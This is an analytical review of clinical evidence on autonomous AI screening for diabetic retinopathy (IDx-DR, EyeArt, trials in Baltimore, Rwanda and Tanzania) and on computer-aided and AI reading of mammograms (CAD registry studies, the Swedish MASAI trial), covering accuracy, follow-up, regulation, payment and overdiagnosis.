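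The FDA's summary covers benefit and risk in about a page. It lists as benefits "potential increased access" to screening and the "potential prevention of significant vision loss" through "potential timely treatment". The reviewers did not claim that anyone had measured these benefits. They concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks, which is the legal test for a device of this kind. That judgement was defensible because the test carries little physical risk and the disease is well understood.

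The reviewers' argument about risk is less convincing. The main danger is a false negative, which they considered a small risk because retinopathy progresses slowly and a later test would give another chance to find it. Patients should also still see their eye specialist as usual, so the yearly examination would catch some of the missed cases. The reviewers did not consider false positives a serious risk because a yearly visit to a specialist was already the standard of care.

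IDx-DR mainly benefits people who skip the yearly eye examination, since those who attend every year gain little from it. But people who never attend have no yearly visit at which its mistakes could be corrected. The slow progression of the disease protects them better, provided that they return to the clinic and repeat the test.

The special controls that the FDA imposed are now in the federal regulations, and eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* has the current text. Besides accuracy data, the manufacturer must provide a training programme for operators, test whether it works, and have a protocol stating how large a software change would require a new submission. The regulation sets no minimum for sensitivity or specificity, so reviewers decide for each new product what is good enough.

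The label must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. The manufacturer does not have to measure how many patients get that care. Researchers studied this after authorisation. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes one such study, the ACCESS trial in young people with diabetes.

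## IDx-DR and its rivals after authorisation

Since the FDA authorised IDx-DR, researchers have studied how many patients with a positive result see a specialist, how well such software reads routine photographs and how many clinics use it. Digital Diagnostics now sells IDx-DR as LumineticsCore. According to a review in Retinal Physician, the FDA has cleared two other systems for diabetic retinopathy, Eyenuk's EyeArt (first cleared in 2020) and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS. Most of the later American evidence concerns IDx-DR and EyeArt.

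### The ACCESS trial

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Risa Wolf and colleagues enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at the Johns Hopkins children's diabetes centre in Baltimore. They report the trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. The participants had type 1 or type 2 diabetes, no known retinopathy and no eye examination in the past six months. The investigators randomly assigned 81 to an IDx-DR test during the same clinic visit and 83 to a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to get one.

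All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination. In the referral group, 18 of the 82 people analysed (22%) did so within six months.

The study's design largely determined this result. Patients in the AI group were already in the clinic with the camera when their families agreed to take part, and the test took 5 to 10 minutes. Families in the other group had to book an appointment and make another journey. If the clinic had photographed everyone and sent the pictures to a human reader, it would also have tested nearly 100% of patients.

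Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the software with teleretinal screening, in which people read the retinal photographs remotely. They chose referral to an eye doctor instead because it is the standard of care, and they argue that remote reading networks vary widely and that nobody has validated them against patient outcomes. They gave the referral group more help than patients usually get, and had expected about 60% of that group to attend. Referral is the right comparison for a clinic choosing between a camera and a referral letter, since the product's main attraction is avoiding the extra journey. But the trial could not separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of having a camera on site.

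The secondary outcome was follow-through. Of the 25 people the software flagged, 16 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. These groups are not comparable, despite the randomisation, because the software's result selected the 25. They had just heard that they had signs of eye disease, whereas the 82 had heard only that they were due for a check. Among everyone in each group, 16 of 81 people in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the referral group saw a specialist, so the software did not increase the number of specialist visits.

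Most of the 25 positive results were probably wrong. A retina specialist reviewed all the photographs, and against that review the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. If *d* is the number of people with disease, the software flagged all *d* of them plus 21.1% of the rest:

*d* + 0.211 × (81 − *d*) = 25, which gives *d* ≈ 10.

About 10 of the 25 had the disease and about 15 did not, a positive predictive value of 40%. The specialist saw only the same photographs, and a fuller examination might have found the disease in a few of the 15. The 100% sensitivity rests on only about 10 cases, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 69%.

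Even so, the software probably sent more people with diabetic eye disease to specialists than the referral letters did. Each group should have included about 10 people with the disease. In the referral group, 18 people saw a specialist and none of them had it. In the AI group, 16 people saw a specialist, and about six of them had the disease if people with true and false positives attended at the same rate. The trial was too small to be sure of the difference, and the paper does not report how many of the 16 had it.

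The FDA has not authorised IDx-DR for anyone under 22, so every participant was outside its indication for use. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their earlier study in young people found a low risk of false negatives, and that the specialist's review was meant to catch missed disease. The paper lists Digital Diagnostics among its affiliations, and Abràmoff is the last author.

### The trials in Rwanda and Tanzania

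Two African trials used a fairer comparison, in which both groups had their eyes photographed at the same visit and differed in how and when they got the result.

Every participant in the Rwandan trial, RAIDERS, had already had a positive result from Cybersight AI, another retinal system. The investigators randomly assigned 136 of them to hear the result at once and 139 to hear by text message and phone three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51.5% of the first group attended the specialist visit, compared with 39.6% of the second. It lists the follow-up period as 12 months, but the investigators counted visits within 30 days of the patient hearing about the referral.

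The p-value was 0.048, and it would have been about 0.06 if one fewer person had attended in the group that got results immediately, so the trial is modest evidence of a small effect. It is also evidence for giving results immediately rather than for AI itself, because a human grader in the clinic could have done the same, though few Rwandan clinics are likely to have one.

The Tanzanian trial was much larger, with 2,378 people attending screening across 24 hospitals. Its registration, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (ISRCTN, 2023), describes two pathways. In one, the SELENA+ system graded the photographs on the spot, and a member of the screening team told patients the result and counselled those who needed a referral. In the other, staff took the photographs back to the eye hospital, where a trainee ophthalmologist graded them two to four weeks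 later. The hospital then gave patients the same counselling by phone.

Graders certified in the United Kingdom decided which participants had retinopathy that needed referral. The primary outcome was the share of these participants who attended the specialist clinic within eight weeks of screening. This is a better measure than the one in ACCESS, because people whose disease the software missed still count in the denominator. Healthy people who attended because of a false positive would not improve the result.

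The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that 35.9% of patients with true disease attended in the AI group, compared with 18.2% in the other group. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other. The London-based centre led the trial, and charities funded it.

Part of the gap may come from the eight-week limit. Patients who waited two to four weeks for a result had only four to six weeks left to attend, and some may have come later. Even if the whole difference is real, almost two thirds of the people with disease in the AI group had not seen a specialist after eight weeks. The trial also cannot separate the effect of a quick result from that of face-to-face counselling, which the International Centre for Eye Health suggests may explain some of the gain.

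### What the pooled studies of attendance show

Two meta-analyses have combined studies of this kind. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled six studies of 20,108 people and found an odds ratio of 1.89 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 2.01).

The narrow interval is misleading. The analysis combines two different outcomes, having the annual eye test and seeing a specialist after a positive result. Of the 20,108 people, 17,590 come from a single study of the Johns Hopkins clinics, which measured the annual test and counted an AI test in the clinic as one. The pooled figure is lower than the results for both adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), which is possible only if the studies carried different weights in the overall calculation. The Johns Hopkins study almost certainly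 dominated it. For the four studies of specialist visits alone, the odds ratio was 4.04, with a wide interval (1.87 to 8.71).

Rahmati and colleagues also marked down the Rwandan trial for a drop-out rate of 60.4%. That figure is exactly the share of its comparison group who did not attend the specialist visit, so they seem to have mistaken the trial's outcome for missing data.

Leigh and colleagues counted only specialist visits. Their estimate is also 1.89, but it is a risk ratio, with an interval from 1.18 to 3.03. They rate the evidence as low-certainty because results varied so much between studies. Their figures cover people who had been referred, so about one extra patient completes a referral for every four referred. They mistakenly write "for every four screened". Their search ended in February 2025, before the Tanzanian results.

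The table lists the studies they pooled, with the Tanzanian trial added.

| Place and system | Comparison | Attended, AI | Attended, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, IDx-DR (ACCESS) | Referral without a test | 64% | 22% |
| St Louis, EyeArt | Earlier patients, referred without a test | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| Stanford, IDx-DR | Earlier patients, photographs read remotely | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| China, DeepDR | Earlier patients, photographs read by people | 77.8% | 58.4% |
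| Thailand, ARDA | Alternate weeks, photographs read by nurses | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |
| Rwanda, Cybersight AI | Randomised, result after 3–5 days | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Tanzania, SELENA+ | Randomised, result after 2–4 weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |

The biggest differences in attendance come from Baltimore and St Louis, where the comparison group had no test and so had less reason to attend. The St Louis clinic also phoned patients with a positive AI result to book their appointments. The Thai system sent text reminders, and the Chinese one gave patients written advice on treating their diabetes. Any of these measures could have raised attendance without AI.

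The Thai study may be the only null result. Leigh and colleagues write in their text that the comparison group's attendance was 77.3% and the difference was not statistically significant, but their table gives 70.9%. With the patient numbers in that table, an 18-point gap would be highly significant, so it is unclear whether their study found an effect.

There are two versions of the Stanford figures. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) gives a follow-up rate of 69.2% with AI and describes it as roughly three times the 12% with human readers. Three times 12% is close to the 35.5% in the table, which counts only visits to the university's own eye institute and is the fair figure to compare with 12%. The 69.2% probably includes visits elsewhere. Under Stanford's third arrangement, which combined AI with human readers, only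 11.7% of patients attended follow-up, no better than with human readers alone.

The two randomised trials with comparable groups provide the best evidence. They suggest that where results would otherwise take days or weeks, a prompt AI result leads 12 to 18 more of every 100 flagged or diseased patients to see a specialist.

### Annual testing at Johns Hopkins

In 2020 Johns Hopkins Medicine began using IDx-DR in some of its primary care clinics. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared those clinics with the rest. The share of patients with diabetes who had their eyes tested each year rose from 46.1% in 2019 to 54.5% in 2021 at clinics with the software, and stayed at about 40% elsewhere. After adjustment for differences such as income and insurance, testing rose 7.6 percentage points more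 at the clinics with the software (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

Among the larger groups, Black patients gained most, with testing up 12.2 points at the AI clinics and down slightly elsewhere. Asian patients and people whose preferred language was not English gained little. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and the pandemic fell between the two years, so some of the difference may have other causes. Abràmoff is also an author of this paper. Still, it gives a more realistic estimate than ACCESS of how a camera in the clinic affects testing. ACCESS tested all of its volunteers, but about 45% of patients at the Johns Hopkins clinics with the software still went a year without a test.

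Huang and colleagues did not measure how many of those with a positive result then saw an ophthalmologist, and they recommend studying it.

### How accurate the systems are on routine images

The pivotal trial of IDx-DR found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, and the figures usually quoted for EyeArt are 96% and 88%. Later studies on routine photographs suggest that sensitivity often remains high but false positives can be much more common.

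Eyenuk's EyeArt has the most data. A meta-analysis of 17 studies and 162,695 examinations found a pooled sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system*. Specificity varied slightly with vendor involvement. Ansari and colleagues summarise an English study of 30,405 screening episodes in which EyeArt found 95.7% of the disease that needed referral and all of the proliferative disease, but cleared only 54% of the people who did not need a referral.

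That would be a poor result for an autonomous test in an American clinic, where each positive leads to a specialist appointment. It matters less in England, which has considered using such software as a first filter. Human graders would check everything it flags, so a false positive would take a few minutes of a grader's time.

The largest recent comparison also comes from the English programme. In 2025 Rudnicka and colleagues published tests of eight systems with European approval on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. According to the review in Retinal Physician, the systems found between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative disease, against 96.4% for the first human grader. Sensitivity for all disease needing referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and results differed little by age, sex or ethnic group. False positives varied far more, from 4.3% of people with no visible retinopathy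 for the best system to 61.4% for the worst. Used across England, the best would take about 1.7 million visits a year off the human graders, and the worst about 572,000.

An earlier American comparison, in which seven systems read 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans, was less favourable. Sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and one system found only 74% of the proliferative disease, significantly less than the human graders. The published results do not name the systems, so a clinic cannot tell whether the one it uses was among the worst.

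The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a study that named the systems it compared. The researchers began with 26 systems, but only four met their criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication. Some developers declined, and those with weaker products may have been more likely to do so. The four systems read photographs of 689 Tanzanian patients, more than half of whom needed a referral. The table applies each system's measured accuracy to 1,000 people, 120 of whom need a referral, which is close to the English rate of 12.2%.

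| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | Flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI | 93.7% | 70.3% | 112 | 8 | 261 |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | 110 | 10 | 238 |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 107 | 13 | 204 |
| Ophtai | 83.9% | 79.0% | 101 | 19 | 185 |

Medios AI would find 11 more cases than Ophtai but make 76 more unnecessary referrals. Either choice could be sensible, depending on how many specialists are available. Three systems found all 93 cases of proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one.

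Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues tested a system on 193 Australian patients, among whom disease was rare (*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, 2018). It flagged 17 patients, only two of whom had disease that needed a referral. Its specificity was still 92%, slightly higher than that of IDx-DR in its pivotal trial.

The grading scale can change the results as much as the choice of software. In a Dutch diabetes programme, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the images on a European scale, but 68% when they used the international one, according to Ansari and colleagues. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was about 62% to 64%. The 2018 study used images from routine care, whereas in the pivotal trial clinic staff took new photographs until the software accepted them.

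Unreadable photographs are more common in routine use than in the pivotal trial, where operators could use eye drops when needed. Many clinics skip the drops because they take time and blur the patient's vision for hours. At Stanford, which used IDx-DR without drops, 35% of images were ungradable, according to Leigh and colleagues. At a St Louis clinic that used EyeArt without drops, 29.4% were. Clinics usually refer these patients too, so some specialist appointments go to people for whom the software gave no result. In ACCESS, every image was usable without drops, but the participants were young, and young people have wider pupils and clearer lenses than most adults with diabetes.

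### Adoption and payment in the United States

Since January 2021, American clinics have had a billing code, 92229, for retinal photographs that software reads without a clinician. Shah, Sokol and colleagues measured its use in a study published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in October 2024. According to Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, they searched the records of about five million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. From 2021 to 2023 the code appeared in 3,440 of 154,136 imaging cases (2.2%), and 0.09% of the patients had the test. Use barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

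Some later accounts misdescribe these numbers, including Eyes On Eyecare, which calls them insurance claims. They come from a network of health records, which may miss small practices. The 2.2% is a poor measure of the software's share of screening, because most of the other imaging was OCT scans, which mainly take place in eye clinics. The dataset includes about 7,400 patients whose photographs a person read remotely between 2019 and 2023, so AI accounted for a substantial share of a very small amount of screening. The 0.09% is more informative. Its denominator is presumably the patients seen since 2021, because 3,440 is only 0.07% of all the patients in the dataset.

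More than 80% of the patients who had the AI test were in the South. Almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of imaging. This suggests that a few health systems account for most of the use, and that the software reaches some of the patients who tend to miss eye examinations.

Shah and colleagues list cost, lack of awareness and the difficulty of fitting the software into a clinic's systems as obstacles. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has not made the test especially profitable. The national payment for code 92229 was $40.28 in 2023, according to Eyes On Eyecare, compared with $29.14 when a physician reads the photographs. The clinic has to pay for the camera, the software and the link to its records out of this.

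*A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association endorsed the autonomous test in its 2020 standards of care, and that the body that runs HEDIS, a widely used set of quality measures for health plans, changed its wording so that the test counts as an eye examination. A health plan therefore gets credit once the patient has had the test. Neither this credit nor the clinic's payment under the billing code depends on whether a patient with a positive result then sees a specialist, and many patients are lost at that step.

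The savings that studies find depend heavily on their assumptions. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports an analysis of 202 people who had the EyeArt test at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario. The cost per diagnosed case was C$620 with AI, and would have been C$1,284 if every patient had gone to an ophthalmologist. But direct healthcare costs were nearly the same, at C$7,919 per 100 patients with AI and C$8,240 without it. About 98% of the saving came from patients' and carers' time, lost income and travel.

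Dividing the total costs by the cost per case gives 22 diagnosed cases per 100 patients in both scenarios, so the analysis appears to count everyone the software flagged as a true case. At the specificity EyeArt has shown elsewhere, many of them would not have the disease. The ophthalmologist scenario was hypothetical and assumed that every patient attended, though patients often do not. These two assumptions bias the results in different directions, and the study does not show what a real screening programme would cost.

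### Whether any of this has saved sight

None of these studies measured patients' eyesight. Leigh and colleagues searched five databases, described the evidence on clinical outcomes as limited, and pooled results on attendance. The Tanzanian trial's plans came closest, with the number of patients who received their first treatment for retinopathy listed on ISRCTN as a secondary outcome and a model to estimate the gain in quality of life. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* reports that another trial, under way in American clinics that serve poorer patients, also focuses on detection and on whether patients complete their referrals.

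Screening can probably save sight when the rest of the system works. England has invited people with diabetes for regular retinal photographs since 2003, and nearly 83% attended in 2017–18. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. Treatment and diabetes care also improved over those years, and human graders read the photographs. The review in Retinal Physician attributes such gains to how the whole programme is organised, including its capacity to treat the people whose disease it detects.

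A rough calculation shows why nobody has run a trial with eyesight as the outcome. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and 190 have mtmDR, the rate among the unenriched participants in the IDx-DR pivotal trial. If the software brings an extra 18% of them to a specialist, as in Tanzania, that is 34 more people. Without treatment, about 18.5% of people at this stage develop proliferative disease within three years, which would be about six of the 34. Treatment would prevent severe vision loss in only some of those six. Investigators would have to follow many thousands of people for several years to detect a difference that small.

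## Mammography: the early computer aids and the newer AI readers

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes offer it to women without symptoms to find cancer early. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more images, and a doctor may then take a sample of tissue (a biopsy). Screening typically finds about five cancers in every 1,000 women. Most European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

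Companies have sold two generations of software to help radiologists read mammograms. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which dates from the late 1990s, marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. The newer AI readers, trained on large collections of mammograms, also score how likely the whole examination is to show cancer.

### What the approval studies of computer-aided detection measured

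In June 1998 the FDA approved the first CAD product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, by premarket approval. The radiologist read the films as usual, then switched on the software and looked again at the places it had marked. The FDA (1998) announced that ImageChecker had raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in every 100 to almost 88, and that the manufacturer's studies had covered more than 40,000 mammograms.

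The evidence on missed cancers was retrospective. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, started from 1,083 cancers found by screening and obtained the woman's previous mammogram in 427 cases. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of those earlier mammograms should have led to a recall, and the software marked the cancer in 89 of them (77%). If the original radiologists had acted on all 89 marks, their sensitivity would have risen from 79% to 95%. The FDA's smaller gain of eight cancers per 100 appears to count only the half of the missed cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Both gains are estimates, because the original radiologists never saw the marks.

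The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) gives a fuller account of the same kind of evidence for a rival product, Second Look. The software looked for dense, roughly round patches and for clusters of more than three calcium specks within 3 millimetres of one another. The manufacturer collected 377 mammograms that radiologists had passed as clear before the woman's cancer was found. In 177 of them, at least one of three panel radiologists asked for further tests at the spot where the cancer later appeared.

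Second Look marked 62.7% of these 177 cancers. To estimate how many of the marks a radiologist would act on, the investigators weighted each marked cancer by the share of the three panel members who had flagged it, so a cancer flagged by two members counted as two thirds. This gave 80.3 cancers out of at most 306 visible in hindsight, so the manufacturer said the software would cut missed cancers by at least 26%.

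The manufacturer also had to show that the software's marks would not lead radiologists to send many more women for tests. Ten radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms, recorded their decisions, and then looked again with the marks. They wanted further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and for 677 afterwards, and the FDA accepted the increase as insignificant. At the usual rate, fewer than 20 of the women screened would have had cancer, too few to show whether the software helped radiologists find more cancers.

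This design measures only what the marks add to a reading that the radiologist has already completed. It cannot detect a change in the first reading, for instance if the radiologist looks less carefully because a second check is coming. The data showed a sign of such a change, as the same radiologists had asked for further tests in 13.3% of cases in the months before the study but in 16.6% during it, before they saw any marks. The FDA's summary attributes the difference to natural variation between periods, which is possible. The radiologists may also have become more cautious because they knew the software was about to check them.

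### How Medicare payment spread the software

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress had by then required Medicare to cover CAD, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, which came to over $400 million a year.

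Two studies then measured what happened in ordinary clinics. Both used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of registries that link mammograms to cancer records, so the researchers could also count cancers that screening had missed.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system, during that time, and the researchers compared their results before and after. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, comparing 495,818 that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 that they read without it.

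| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
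| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

In Fenton's study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. According to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the NIH, the American research agency that funded part of the work, each extra diagnosis came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. That ratio seems too favourable to the software, because it appears to rely on a rise in sensitivity that was not statistically significant.

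AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports that the 2007 study drew immediate criticism, and it did have weaknesses. Only 156 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, so the confidence interval for sensitivity, 77% to 89%, was too wide to rule out the gain the FDA had announced. The seven facilities had also used the software for only 18 months on average, though leaving out the first three months at each did not change the result.

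Some researchers found a benefit. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study, based on historical comparisons, in which a single reader's sensitivity rose with CAD and recalls rose only slightly. According to NEJM Clinician, Fenton's larger 2011 study of 1.6 million mammograms found no change in sensitivity, while recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a much smaller increase than in 2007.

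Lehman's data are the most convincing on whether CAD helps. They cover 271 radiologists, many of them well past the learning stage, and the adjusted confidence interval is compatible with a gain in sensitivity of at most about one percentage point. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup. They did not find more false alarms with CAD, so the harm that Fenton reported in 2007 may have been limited to the early years. Neither study was randomised, and the women in Lehman's two groups differed in ethnicity, though the researchers adjusted for this.

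In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for CAD. He also wanted society not to invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they worked in practice. Medicare later included the payment for CAD in the price of the mammogram.

### Why extra marks did not find extra cancers

The software put up to four marks on an average examination. Lehman and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which CAD found one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks and still take the correct one seriously. The approval studies had shown that the software often marked cancers that radiologists had missed, but a radiologist who has just dismissed a few hundred false marks may well dismiss a correct one too.

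Radiologists also seem to have relied on the absence of marks. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, describes an experiment in which radiologists read the same mammograms with and without the software. Of the cancers the software marked, they found 83.1% with its help and 82.7% without. Of those it missed, they found only 30.1% with the software, compared with 37.4% without. Overall sensitivity fell slightly, from 63.2% to 62%, because the loss on unmarked cancers outweighed the small gain on marked ones.

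Most of the extra cancers found with CAD were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. DCIS often shows as calcium specks, which the software was good at marking. Doctors cannot reliably tell which cases would become invasive cancer and which would never cause harm. In both registry studies, radiologists with CAD found more DCIS and slightly fewer invasive cancers, but the only statistically significant difference was the increase in DCIS in Lehman's study.

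The British instead used CAD to replace the second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women, most of whose mammograms were read both by one reader with the software and by two readers. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, although recalls were slightly higher with the software (3.9% against 3.4%). This result, from using the software to save labour, was better than any in the American registries.

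### What the FDA required of the newer readers

In 2020, years after the registry studies were published, the FDA moved CAD software for mammography from class III to class II, so new products no longer needed premarket approval. According to Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, the special controls require evidence that the software improves readers' performance in the intended population, measured by sensitivity, specificity and similar figures. A manufacturer can supply this evidence from a reader study, without following patients in a clinic.

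The FDA has cleared the newer AI readers through its 510(k) process on the same kind of evidence. According to Innolitics' summary of the MammoScreen clearance, radiologists in the reader study had an AUC of 0.769 alone and 0.798 with the software. For the predicate, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, the AUC had risen from 0.866 to 0.887. The unaided AUCs differ because the two companies used different test cases, so the figures cannot show which product is better.

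In the Transpara study, 14 radiologists each read 240 mammograms, 100 of which showed cancer. According to *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79% with the software, and reading took no longer. Unlike in the CAD approval studies, the radiologists read the cases with the software's help, which was an important improvement. But about two in five cases had cancer, compared with nearer one in 200 in a screening clinic, and the CAD experience suggests that radiologists behave differently when almost every alarm is false.

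### The Swedish trial of AI-supported reading

MASAI, the largest randomised trial of an AI reader with results so far, also used Transpara. Between 2021 and 2022, investigators led from Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Lund University lists charitable and public bodies as the trial's funders, whereas the makers of IDx-DR and Second Look ran their own trials to get their products authorised.

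In the AI group, the software first gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier examinations the software also marked suspicious areas, much as CAD had done.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
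| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators reported the results in three stages, beginning with a safety check on 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the increase in cancers found at that stage was just short of significance (a ratio of 1.2, *p* = 0.052), so the investigators could say only that detection had not fallen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51) with all the women included. False positives did not rise significantly, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The 44% refers to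 readings, not hours, and the remaining readings probably included a larger share of hard cases.

The mix of extra cancers was also better than with CAD. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive, most of them small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more high-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to become invasive, but no more low-grade ones.

### Interval cancers

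The third stage, published in January 2026, concerned interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Usually the woman has found a lump herself.

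Counting interval cancers is a better way to judge a screening test than counting the cancers it finds, because a test can find more cancers even if all the extra ones are harmless. The number of interval cancers falls only if the test catches tumours that would otherwise have caused symptoms within a couple of years. Interval cancers also tend to grow faster than the cancers screening finds, and women who have them are more likely to die.

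MASAI's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading, with far fewer readings, did not raise the rate of interval cancers. The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target.

The trial of more than 100,000 women did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) lists the 12% reduction among the trial's achievements, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes it as non-significant. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive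 (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive type (43 against 59), but each of these differences could be due to chance.

### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. She may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry without benefit. Doctors cannot tell which women are overdiagnosed, because they treat the tumour and never see what it would have done if left untreated. Researchers can only estimate how many there are by comparing large groups over many years.

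In MASAI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In all, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a difference of 65. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, roughly the same number in each should have had a tumour. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that most of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed undetected for at least two years.

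Some of the 65 cancers would have been found at the next screening round, so AI brought those diagnoses forward, probably to the women's benefit. Others might never have come to light. Following the women through later rounds can separate the two possibilities. If AI found the cancers earlier, later rounds should find fewer in the AI group, and if it found harmless ones, the gap will remain. The investigators have called for this research.

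The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, since most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a harmless invasive tumour would also be small and confined to the breast. The lack of any increase in low-grade DCIS, where researchers most suspect overdiagnosis, is better evidence.

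Overdiagnosis also raises the sensitivity figures, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a success for the test. If the AI group had had only 355 cancers, like the other group, and 82 had still been interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been about 77%, not 80.5%. The true figure probably lies between the two, compared with 73.8% in the other group.

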